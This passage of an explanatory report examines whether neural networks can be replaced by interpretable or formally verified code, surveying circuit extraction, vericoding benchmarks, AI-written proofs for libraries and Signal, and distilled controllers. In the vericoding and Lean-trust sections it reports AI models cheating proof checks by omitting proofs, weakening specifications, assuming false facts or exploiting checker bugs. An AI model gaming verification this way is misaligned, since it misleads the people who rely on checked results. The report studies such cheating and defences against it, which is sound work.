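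The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each one, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

One circuit closes quotations using 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second's to the output. Somani's three-connection circuit has the same overall form.

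One such explanation, of a circuit for closing nested lists, revealed a weakness in the full model. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which is high enough, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The explanation therefore predicts that the model will fail on long nested lists. The full model did fail on them, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

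This is strong evidence for the explanation, but not a proof. Gao and colleagues accept that even their tests of the circuits are an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Somani used material derived from their quotation circuit to test a short program that matched every example in a finite data set. A solver still found an input on which the program was wrong, a quotation mark between two exclamation marks.

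Sparse models may also be readable weight by weight. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of their nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

The main obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have also not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models.

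They have also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one. They leave the ordinary model unchanged and train the sparse one to match its computations, along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. The sparse model is a kind of replacement network, so a certificate would again need a proved limit on the mismatch between the two.

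### Very small networks that resist explanation

Even small networks can be hard to understand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest one its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but did not succeed.

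ARC requires an explanation of a network to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy, derived from the weights without running the network on sample inputs. As a practical target, the estimate should be at least as accurate as one obtained by random sampling with the same amount of computation.

A network with 10 parameters passes easily. It reads two numbers and reports the position of the smaller one. Researchers calculated from its weights that it should err only when the numbers are almost equal, about once in 13,000 cases, which is very close to the error rate they measured.

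The network with 432 parameters takes ten numbers and reports the position of the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. Using the identity from the first worked example, ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, the researchers found that one neuron approximately tracks the largest number up to a recent point in the list. Other neurons compare the latest number with the maximum of the list so far, in some cases with one number left out. Leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the maximum. In the list 3, 9, 7, for example, the maximum falls from 9 to 7 if the 9 is left out.

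The researchers used this idea to build a larger network by hand, with 99% accuracy. But they could not explain most of the original network's 16 hidden neurons this way, or derive that network's accuracy from its weights.

Writing a good program for a task is different from extracting the one a network has learned. A programmer can write code that finds the second-largest number, and prove it correct, without looking at a network. Extraction matters when the network has learned something that nobody knows how to program, and in those cases researchers have no handwritten solution to guide them.

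Hilton (2026) still called ARC's networks uninterpreted in an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*. The estimation method has progressed, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to beat sampling by calculating how the weights transform the distribution of inputs. However, it does so for wide networks with random weights, which have not learned any algorithm to extract.

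### How the results compare

The table includes the MIPS adder for comparison. The agreement column shows how well each program, circuit or explanation matches the network or the right answers.

| Work | Model size | Task | Domain | Agreement | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS | Hidden state of 2 numbers | Binary addition | All pairs of ten-bit numbers | Program and network agree on 65,536 test examples | Program is correct, ignoring the final carry |
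| Huang and colleagues | 1–4 layers | 8 algorithmic tasks and 9 formal languages | Inputs of up to 150 tokens | Program matches the model on at least 90% of sampled inputs | None for the shortened programs |
| Somani | About 8,000 parameters | Closing quotations and brackets | 128 inputs per task | Circuits are right on all inputs | Circuits are correct and withstand small internal changes |
| Somani | GPT-2 size | Closing quotations | 1,280 listed prompts | Rebuilt circuit is right on all prompts | Rebuilt circuit is correct and withstands small internal changes |
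| Somani | GPT-2 size | Closing brackets | 512 new prompts | Circuit is right on all prompts, but only with all 144 heads | None |
| Gao and colleagues | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 20 choices in Python code | Sampled prompts | Circuits reach a set performance target | None |
| ARC | 432 parameters | Position of the second-largest number | Lists of ten random numbers | Explanation covers only some neurons | None for the network's accuracy |

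## Can AI write the verified code without anyone opening the network?

Researchers have extracted programs from the weights of small networks, but not from a whole language model. In his recent talks, Tegmark relies more on vericoding, which doesn't require anyone to look inside the network. A person writes the specification, an AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small checker determines whether the proof is valid.

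In his 2025 talk, Tegmark imagined that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had found a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. People would ask Bengio to write the algorithm as code, which they would then verify, rather than put him in the rocket to steer it.

Vericoding has a practical advantage over extraction because more capable models tend to write better programs and proofs, while larger networks are usually harder to reverse-engineer. However, people still have to run an uncertified model to get the program.

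### One function from specification to proof

The earlier function max2, which returns the larger of two numbers, is short enough to show in full. This version is in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker:

```
def max2 (a b : Int) : Int :=
  if a ≥ b then a else b

theorem max2_spec (a b : Int) :
    max2 a b ≥ a ∧ max2 a b ≥ b ∧
    (max2 a b = a ∨ max2 a b = b) := by
  unfold max2
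  split <;> omega
```

The person supplies the theorem statement and the first line, which gives the function's name and types. The symbols ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or", so the theorem is that the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them. This is the proof obligation, and it applies to every pair of whole numbers.

The AI writes the program, which is the line that begins with "if", and the proof, which is the last two lines. The proof replaces max2 with its definition, splits it into two cases, and uses omega, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, to prove each one. If a ≥ b, the result is a, which is at least a, at least b and equal to a. Otherwise the result is b, which is larger than a.

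Lean's kernel, the small part that users have to trust, checks every step of the proof. If the AI had written ≤ instead of ≥, the program would return 2 for the pair (5, 2). The theorem would then be false, and a correct kernel would reject any attempted proof.

### The 2025 benchmark

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2025) presents 12,504 specifications. Of these, 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. The tasks come from programming exercises, the documentation of mathematical software and earlier verification benchmarks. Most ask for a single function, and a solution typically takes fewer than 100 lines.

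One task is to add two binary numbers of any length, given as lists of bits with the lowest digit first. The result must be a list of bits whose value is the exact sum. The adder that MIPS extracted would fail this specification because it drops the final carry.

Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after a failure. A script rejected answers in which the model cheated, for example by leaving out the proof, weakening the specification, or assuming something false, which makes anything provable. The table shows results for tasks that passed the researchers' quality checks, and excludes a large set of Lean tasks with weaker specifications.

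| Task | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Write and prove code in Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |
| Write and prove code in Rust | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Write and prove code in Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Prove given code in Dafny | 89% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 96% |

Tegmark quotes the scores in the last column, which combine the successes of several models. This is less generous than it sounds, because anyone with a proof checker can give a task to every model and keep whichever answer the checker accepts.

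Tegmark's reported rise from 68% to 96% in about a year exaggerates the progress on proving given code, because the 96% combines the results of multiple models. The 68% came from one model, Claude 3 Opus, in June 2024, so the fair comparison is with the 89% that Claude Opus 4.1 achieved alone.

Dafny scored high, but its users have to trust a large automatic prover, as do users of Verus. Lean's users have to trust only a small kernel, but Lean had the lowest score. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that this is because models had been trained on Lean mainly for mathematics, not for programs.

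They also inspected a sample of the successful answers by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language. In those cases, the model had proved that its code met the specification, but the specification didn't fully capture the original task.

### Scores in late 2026

The 2025 collection includes all 189 Lean tasks from an earlier benchmark, Verina. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 15% of them, more than any other model, and the models together solved 25%. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 189.

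Better models are only part of the reason. The 2026 models worked as coding agents, which can run Lean repeatedly instead of getting five attempts. The tasks had also been public for more than a year, so some solutions may have been in the models' training data.

Another benchmark, *AlgoVeri*, contains 77 classical algorithms, which are harder to prove correct. When Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in February, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny. By October, the four models that Li and colleagues tested as ordinary coding agents each solved 69 to 71 of the 77 tasks in Lean, or about 90%.

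The same models solved 75 or 76 tasks in MAESTRO, a system in which several AI workers attempt parts of a proof and explain why they failed. An AI coordinator reads these explanations and changes the plan. GPT-5.4, an older model, solved 70 tasks in MAESTRO, compared with 65 in an earlier system. The way people organise the work can therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

In one of the 77 tasks, attempting a proof revealed an error that tests had missed. The task was to implement push–relabel, an algorithm that calculates how much can flow through a network of pipes or roads. The specification had an unusual rule for connections listed twice. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both wrote the textbook algorithm, which passed every test that an AI judge tried. Some steps of the proof then failed, and a worker found an input on which the program violated the specification. Opus 5 repaired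 the program and proved the new version correct.

Earlier in 2026, proving code correct was much harder for models than writing it. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that on VeriContest, a set of 946 programming problems in Rust, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the problems but completed the proof for only 14% when it was given the code. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) cites end-to-end scores of 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 on the problems from the website LeetCode. These results date from May, before the models tested in October, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

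Larger programs remain difficult. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write and prove 43 whole software projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. By August 2026, the best agent had fully solved 27 projects, and ten had not been fully solved by any agent tested.

One of their examples, a small bank ledger, shows why whole projects are harder. Its specification requires an account that did not already exist to have a balance of zero after it is created. The proof depends on the three functions that check whether an account exists, create it and look up its balance. If the agent rewrites one of them to make another proof easier, this proof may stop working. Ye and colleagues found that agents often failed to coordinate such changes, and that they tried to prove specifications one by one instead of first proving facts that several proofs could use.

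The scoring is also strict, because a project counts only if the agent proves every specification. There are about 63 per project on average. If an agent had a 99% chance of proving each one, and the chances were independent, it would complete such a project only about half the time:

0.99^63 ≈ 53%

### Proofs about software that people use

Developers often test open-source libraries by fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how Claude turned such tests into proofs for 123 libraries. Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem, and the team included Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had earlier worked on compact proofs about small transformers.

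The libraries have 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests feed in data. For each one, Claude proved that the compiled program would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Fuzzing could never have covered all of these inputs, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 of them. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

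The proofs rely on a formal model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. They also assume that each program does one thing at a time and has a fixed amount of memory. They show only that a library does not crash, not that it gives the right output. Because they cover code compiled for RISC-V, they do not apply directly to the versions that run on most laptops and phones, which use other processors.

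People did little of the proving. The existing fuzz tests provided the specifications, so nobody had to write them from scratch for each library. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program with 18,000 processor instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

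Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. This is a stronger property than not crashing.

Another project deals with x86, the type of processor in most servers and many laptops. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a proof that covers everything a compiled Linux program does from start to finish. Because the proof is about the compiled program, users don't have to trust the compiler. Experts guided the AI models in this project.

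People had to do even more in earlier work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps alone but still needed an expert as "project manager". Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI takes over more of the proving, people have to spend more of their effort choosing the specification and the model of the environment.

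### What users still have to trust

A compression program has an unusually simple specification. If someone compresses data and then decompresses it, the result must be the original data:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that the lean-zip project has used Lean to prove this equation for its own program, with any data and any compression setting.

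But a proof about a program does not cover the other software that the program needs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes a memory error found by fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib. The error was in Lean's runtime, the software that supports Lean programs while they run, which the proof did not cover.

The checker can have bugs too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let the checker accept a proof of something false. It recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, since a model may exploit such flaws or find other ways to cheat. Lean users can reduce this risk by exporting a proof and checking it again with an independent program.

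### The project to verify Signal

In the 2025 talk, Tegmark said that his team was verifying the messaging service Signal, and that it would be the first formally verified messaging app. In April 2026, Signal, the Lean FRO (the organisation that develops Lean) and the Beneficial AI Foundation, with which Tegmark works, announced a public project called Signal Shot. Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained in the talk *Lean* that the project aims to verify both Signal's protocol (the rules for exchanging encrypted messages) and the Rust code that implements it (de Moura, 2026).

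The announcement described a goal, not a finished proof. In *Software Verification in Lean* (2026), the security company Cryspen, which intends to contribute, calls it a challenge to the community. Another company, Runtime Verification, writes in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* that the foundation is funding the proof and that the company plans to take part.

Signal had also used formal verification before. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how researchers analysed and improved a Signal protocol meant to withstand quantum computers. They then worked on a newer protocol, SPQR, from the start of its design to the code. So Tegmark's "first" can only refer to the app as a whole.

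The Beneficial AI Foundation is also working on curve25519-dalek, a Rust cryptography library that Signal uses. The foundation's *Formally Verifying* lists what users of its Verus proofs have to trust: Verus itself, the automatic solver Z3 and the Rust compiler. According to slides by Tegmark, the foundation's tools list every unproved step and every axiom, with a reason for each.

### How much of its knowledge can a model write down?

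These projects verify software that people already knew how to write. Tegmark's plan also requires a network to write down what it alone has learned. He conjectures that more intelligent networks can write down a larger share of what they have learned, but he cited no experiment in the talk.

The rise in vericoding scores may look like evidence for the conjecture, but the conjecture is about a fraction:

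share = knowledge the model can export ÷ all the model's knowledge

The benchmarks measure only something like the top of this fraction. Suppose one model has 100 skills and can write programs for 40 of them, while a stronger model has 1,000 skills and can write programs for 300. The stronger model would do much better at vericoding, but its share would be 30%, compared with 40% for the weaker model.

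The benchmarks also require little knowledge that is found only in the network. Textbooks explain the classical algorithms in AlgoVeri, so a model may have learned them from text. New results, such as the faster algorithms for 3-SAT that AI systems found, are better evidence of such knowledge. Li and colleagues also gave their system, which had no web access, a recent theorem about families of sets to prove. The published proof used two earlier theorems that are missing from Lean's main mathematical library. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each found a proof that did not need those theorems, and the two proofs were unlike the published one and unlike each other.

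Current models can therefore express some new ideas in a form that a machine can check. But they usually reach these ideas by working in words and symbols, which are already close to a program or a proof, so their success is weak evidence about skills that a model uses without writing out steps.

Recognising images is one of those skills. A model labels a photograph as a cat by using its weights, not by following a written method that it could copy into a program. Using the weights does not give the model a description of them. A more intelligent model may be better at devising a method from facts about cats, but that method need not match what its weights do.

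In an experiment by Goworek and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra wrote weights for recognising handwritten digits, and they performed far worse than weights produced by ordinary training. This suggests that a model which can discuss digits in detail may still be unable to write down how to recognise them. But a result for one model cannot show whether the share of its abilities that a model can write down rises or falls with intelligence.

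A direct test would use a series of increasingly capable models. Researchers would measure how well each one recognises images, have it write a program for the same task, and compare the two scores. If a model labelled 98% of images correctly and its program labelled 49% correctly, the program would be half as accurate as the model. Under the conjecture, this proportion would generally rise from one model to the next, across many kinds of skill.

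Such a test would have to forbid programs that train a new neural network. A model could easily write such a program, and the resulting network might recognise cats very well, but its knowledge would again be in weights that nobody understands. Even if the model wrote a readable program instead, nobody could prove it correct without a full specification of what counts as a cat.

Many useful systems need both kinds of knowledge. In Tegmark's rocket example, a model might well be able to write the steering algorithm and prove that it meets a specification. But if the rocket uses a camera to find the docking port, recognising the port in the image may still require a neural network.

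## Does readable or verified code perform as well as the network it replaces?

If code can't match a network's abilities, many developers will keep running the network, however good proofs about code become. Tegmark and Omohundro expect verified code to match the network it replaces. They add that the code might be more efficient, because networks do worse than older methods on some basic tasks, such as estimating values between known data points when there are only a few variables.

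In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning "at the things machine learning is best at". He is happy to use explicit software where it performs better, but he expects some unverified systems to stay in use for other tasks, and someone will have to deal with their risks.

These positions are closer than they look, because Tegmark and Omohundro's claim is about software that already replicates a network's abilities, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone will produce such software for the hardest tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro also grant that learned translators, image generators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. They therefore disagree with Hatfield-Dodds about which abilities a program can reproduce, which depends heavily on the task. Most of the evidence comes from programs that people can read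 or a verifier can handle, and only a few of these come with a proof.

### Predictions from tables of facts

Code does best when the input is a table of meaningful facts, such as people's ages and incomes. Rudin argues that when such data is well prepared, simple models often predict about as accurately as neural networks and other complex models. She calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for this kind of data a myth.

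One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool used in the US justice system to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a program with only three rules. The program predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- male and aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
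- of any age with more than three prior offences

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On the Florida data, COMPAS and the three rules had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute.

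A short program also leaves less room for mistakes in its input. Rudin considers what happens if the people who enter the factors for COMPAS mistype 1% of them. The chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73%

With three entries, it is about 3%.

COMPAS was designed by hand by experts and is not a neural network, so the comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems. However, Rudin also reports that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones are about equally accurate at predicting new arrests for many types of crime. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team gained more by interpreting the results to find and correct faults in the data, and the most accurate models it found were simple.

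Other comparisons partly support her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often have more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found that none was consistently best at classification, so developers may have to try several. They compared these methods only with each other, but they cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against the trade-off between interpretability and performance.

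*XNNTab* (2025) shows that replacing a neural network with a simpler model can reduce performance slightly on one dataset and substantially on another. It compares a neural network with two simple models, logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a decision tree, on seven tabular datasets. On six of them, the better simple model scored at most 0.026 below the network, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and on one of these it scored slightly higher. On the seventh, it scored 0.448 and the network scored 0.632. A third interpretable model matched the network on all seven, but it is itself a neural network with a sparse autoencoder inside, so its results do not show that code could do the same.

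### Copying a controller into a decision tree

A controller repeatedly chooses actions, such as which way to move a paddle or how to balance a robot. The decision trees described earlier, which Bastani and colleagues extracted because trees are easier to verify than networks, come from a method called VIPER. It copies a network's policy (its rule for choosing actions) in four steps:

1. The network plays the game, and VIPER records each situation and the action the network chose.
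2. VIPER fits a decision tree to these records, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly.
3. The tree plays, and VIPER records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. VIPER adds these records to the old ones and fits a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

The third step is needed because a tree that makes a small mistake may end up in situations the network never encountered. The weight in the second step is the future score the network predicts for the action it chooses minus the score it predicts for the worst action. If the ball in Pong is moving away and every action has a predicted score of 15, the weight is 0 because the choice doesn't matter. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst action would lower the predicted score from 15 to 14, the weight is 1.

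On the Atari version of Pong, a tree with 769 nodes and the network both got the maximum score of 21. Without the weights, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to get a perfect score. On a harder task, making a simulated two-legged robot run, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189.

Bastani and colleagues also measured how long it takes to prove that small changes to a situation in Pong will not alter the chosen action. Each proof took less than three seconds for the tree. For a comparable network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Verifiers for networks have improved a great deal since 2018, so the difference may be smaller now.

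Copying a network can introduce faults. The tree for simplified Pong had played perfectly in tests before the verifier found the miss described earlier. The original network did not miss in that case, though it may have had other faults that nobody found. Besides lengthening the paddle, Bastani and colleagues tried adding one node to the tree to make it take a safer action. They then proved that the repaired tree never loses the original game, so in this small example the verified code played no worse than the network.

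Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) later tested the approach more widely in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They copied neural policies into about 40,000 smaller ones, including decision trees, weighted sums and tiny networks, then rewrote the best as plain Python. The copies almost always matched the original on classic control problems such as balancing a pole, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games.

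The programs did much better when fewer values described the situation. Some fairly simple ones could play Pong, which has 20 such values, or make the two-legged robot run, which has 17. None could reach the target score in Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. Kohler and colleagues kept their trees small, with a size setting of at most 128 nodes, so a larger program might still reach it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found room to improve the balance of size and performance in VIPER's trees.

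These programs also receive inputs that a real controller might not have. The trees that play Atari games are given the positions and speeds of objects, not the image on the screen. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that recent interpretable game-playing programs assume access to a neural network that finds the objects. A proof about the tree shows that it chooses well if the positions are right, but not that the network finds the objects correctly.

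### Accuracy on text

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) makes the best direct comparison on real text. It compares small standard transformers with Transformer Programs, which are transformers restricted so that researchers can convert them into Python, on five tasks. The table also gives a simple baseline that ignores word order or, for finding names, the surrounding words. All figures are percentages. The last row combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct.

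| Task | Simple baseline | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify what a question asks about | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Identify the topic of a news sentence | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |
| Tell positive film reviews from negative ones | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Tell subjective sentences from objective ones | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| Find and classify names in news | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |

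The programs scored at most three percentage points below the transformer, and on three tasks they scored slightly or clearly above it. On two of those three, the simple baseline also beat the transformer, so those tasks hardly test the use of context. The result on the third, finding names, is more impressive, but the standard transformer had learned the task from about 14,000 sentences, starting with only ready-made word vectors. Language models pretrained on large amounts of text were already scoring above 90 on the full version of this test.

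On exact tasks such as sorting, the programs fell further behind as the inputs became longer and more varied, trailing by over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. This seems to be because good programs are hard to find, even when they exist. When Friedman and colleagues trained a program to reverse strings of up to 16 symbols, it got about 24% of the symbols right. They then set the attention heads by hand to follow a known solution and trained the rest, and two of three runs reached 99.9%.

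A program with a high accuracy figure can still perform poorly. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is right. On adding one- or two-digit numbers, the best initial program got 75% of the symbols right but less than 3% of the complete answers. Better training data and other changes raised the share of correct answers to 76%, which is still poor for a task that a programmer can solve perfectly in a few lines of code.

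Much of the performance loss occurs when a network is converted into a program. During training, an attention head may combine 60% of one variable with 40% of another. The program has to use just one of them, so later steps no longer receive the mixture they were trained on. In one addition run, a network that still used mixtures got 90.5% of complete answers right, while the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right.

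The outcome was better for a program that counts how often each symbol appears in a list. It made no errors on a sampled test, but a verifier found that it gave the wrong answer for a list of seven 4s. Lee and colleagues traced one cause to the training data, which had no example with seven as an answer. They added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, all of which were correct on all 335,922 possible lists. But for a related task, the verifier took about 100 minutes on inputs of seven tokens and had not finished after eight hours on inputs of eight.

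In a small experiment, Tey and Jiang's *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior* looked for short Python programs that give the same answers as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial language model. One program decides whether to recommend a house from its price, size and distance to a school, and it agreed with the model on 87% of test cases. Another predicts which of two numbers the model will call its favourite. This program always picks the second number and was right 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Tey and Jiang acknowledge that real model behaviour may not always fit into a short program.

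### Why pixels and words are harder

A column in a table already has a meaning. Someone decided that prior offences matter, defined what counts as one and recorded the number, so a program can use it in a single comparison. The three rules for predicting arrests depend on this earlier work.

A pixel means almost nothing by itself. If a camera moves slightly to the left, a cat's ear appears in different pixels, and a rule such as "if pixel 5,000 is dark" stops working. A word means more than a pixel, but its meaning depends on the words around it. "Bank" can refer to the side of a river or a business, and "not bad" is mild praise. A program that works on photographs or sentences first has to turn them into useful facts, and much of what a network learns is how to do this.

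This explains why the results differ so much. VIPER's tree could play Pong with a few hundred comparisons because it was given the ball's position. Tey and Jiang's program for recommending houses had three meaningful numbers to work with. But the program described earlier that compared handwritten digits with average images had only pixels, and it did much worse than a trained network.

The performance gap depends on more than the type of input. Performance dropped sharply on one of the seven tables in *XNNTab* and not at all on some simple text tasks. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts larger gaps where the data has many dimensions, the relationships are complex or the patterns are subtle. Rudin argues that even in computer vision, developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. But the result may be a network that is easier to interpret rather than a short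 program that replaces it.

### What small models can't settle

In the text results, the gap of three percentage points was between code and standard transformers so limited that a method that ignored word order did slightly better on two of the five tasks. People use frontier models for tasks on which no simple method comes close, such as translating a contract or finding a fault in a large program. Matching a small network on film reviews is therefore little evidence that code could replace a frontier model.

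Small losses in accuracy also matter more when a system must take many steps in a row. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a network that gets 99.9% of steps right will finish about 90% of jobs, but a replacement that gets 99% right will finish only about 37%.

The failures also leave the question open, because VIPER and Transformer Programs use fixed training procedures that search a narrow class of programs. Current AI systems can write much longer and more varied code, and may find programs that these procedures miss. The string-reversal experiment shows that a search can fail even when a good program exists.

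A program that exists may still be too large to use. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct program by hand for listing symbols from most to least frequent, using only the operations of Transformer Programs. It needs a lookup table whose size is roughly N^V for inputs of length N with V different symbols. For eight positions and six symbols, that is about 262,000 entries. For the 100-token prompts and 50,000-token vocabulary in the earlier example, it would be

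100^50,000 = 10^100,000

The paper doesn't claim that its program is the smallest possible, and the task takes a few lines in ordinary Python, so the choice of programming language can determine whether replacing a network with code is practical. Nobody knows which language, if any, could express a frontier model's abilities compactly.

### Running costs

When a good short program exists, it usually takes little compute to run. Bastani and colleagues limited their Pong trees to 16 levels, so each decision takes at most 16 comparisons. The network they copied uses nearly all its weights for every decision, though it also interprets the image.

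A program that needs fewer operations than a network may not run faster, because graphics chips handle a network's large, regular calculations much better than programs with many branches. Kohler and colleagues warn that speed comparisons can mislead if one policy uses such hardware and the other runs one step at a time. They therefore ran every policy as plain Python on the same type of processor, which made the comparison fair but doesn't show how fast each would be in practice.

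A model that takes less computation to run can take more work to build. Billa and colleagues call the longer training times of methods that search for very compact models an "interpretability tax". Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take considerable computation and expertise to build, but argues that for high-stakes decisions the effort is worth it to avoid a flawed model. Networks that are merely easier to read can need far more computation, as with the weight-sparse transformers described earlier. Nobody has rewritten a frontier model as code, so we can't compare how much computation the two versions would need to run.

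### What a developer would give up

A developer who deployed only verified code today could still offer sorting, calculation, compression, many control systems and many predictions from tables of data. For some of these tasks, code is both cheaper and more accurate than a network. The developer would have to give up general chatbots, high-quality translation and most image recognition, or keep a network for those parts and verify only the code around it. These abilities account for much of the demand for AI, and Tegmark and Omohundro say people do not know how to program them.

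Competitors who kept their networks could still sell these abilities. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people would stick to safe tools even if AI wrote good ones. A user could ask a tool which action is best, have it answer in robot commands, and repeat the question in a loop. The tool would then act much like an autonomous agent.

Tegmark and Omohundro want global standards to make their proof-checking hardware compulsory, so their plan doesn't rely on developers giving up their networks voluntarily. They write that provably safe infrastructure would be worth considerable inconvenience and possibly enormous expense, and they ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. If code turned out to be less capable than the networks it replaced, their plan would depend on governments accepting that loss and enforcing the rule everywhere.

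Rudin suggests a milder rule, under which nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She thinks a rule is necessary because companies can profit from keeping a secret model in use even when a free one is just as good. Because her rule would ban only black boxes that an interpretable model can match, it would sacrifice almost no performance, but it would also allow every network that outperforms the interpretable alternatives, including the frontier models that most worry Tegmark and Omohundro.

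## Can safety in the real world be written as a formal specification?

Even if developers had verified code that performed as well as any neural network, the proof would guarantee only what the specification requires, and someone has to write that specification. This may take a line or two for a small program, but for a system that acts in the world, people also have to describe the world.

### Specifying a sorted list

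A sorting program should put a list of numbers in order. A first attempt at a specification might be:

for every position i except the last, output[i] ≤ output[i + 1]

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no neighbours in the wrong order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If the counts didn't have to match, a program could turn (3, 1, 3) into (1, 3). The corrected specification allows only the right answer, but it doesn't limit how long the program can take to find it.

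People make this kind of mistake in practice. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the translated specifications in their vericoding benchmark, they found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had been incomplete when people wrote them, and others had lost something when an AI translated them.

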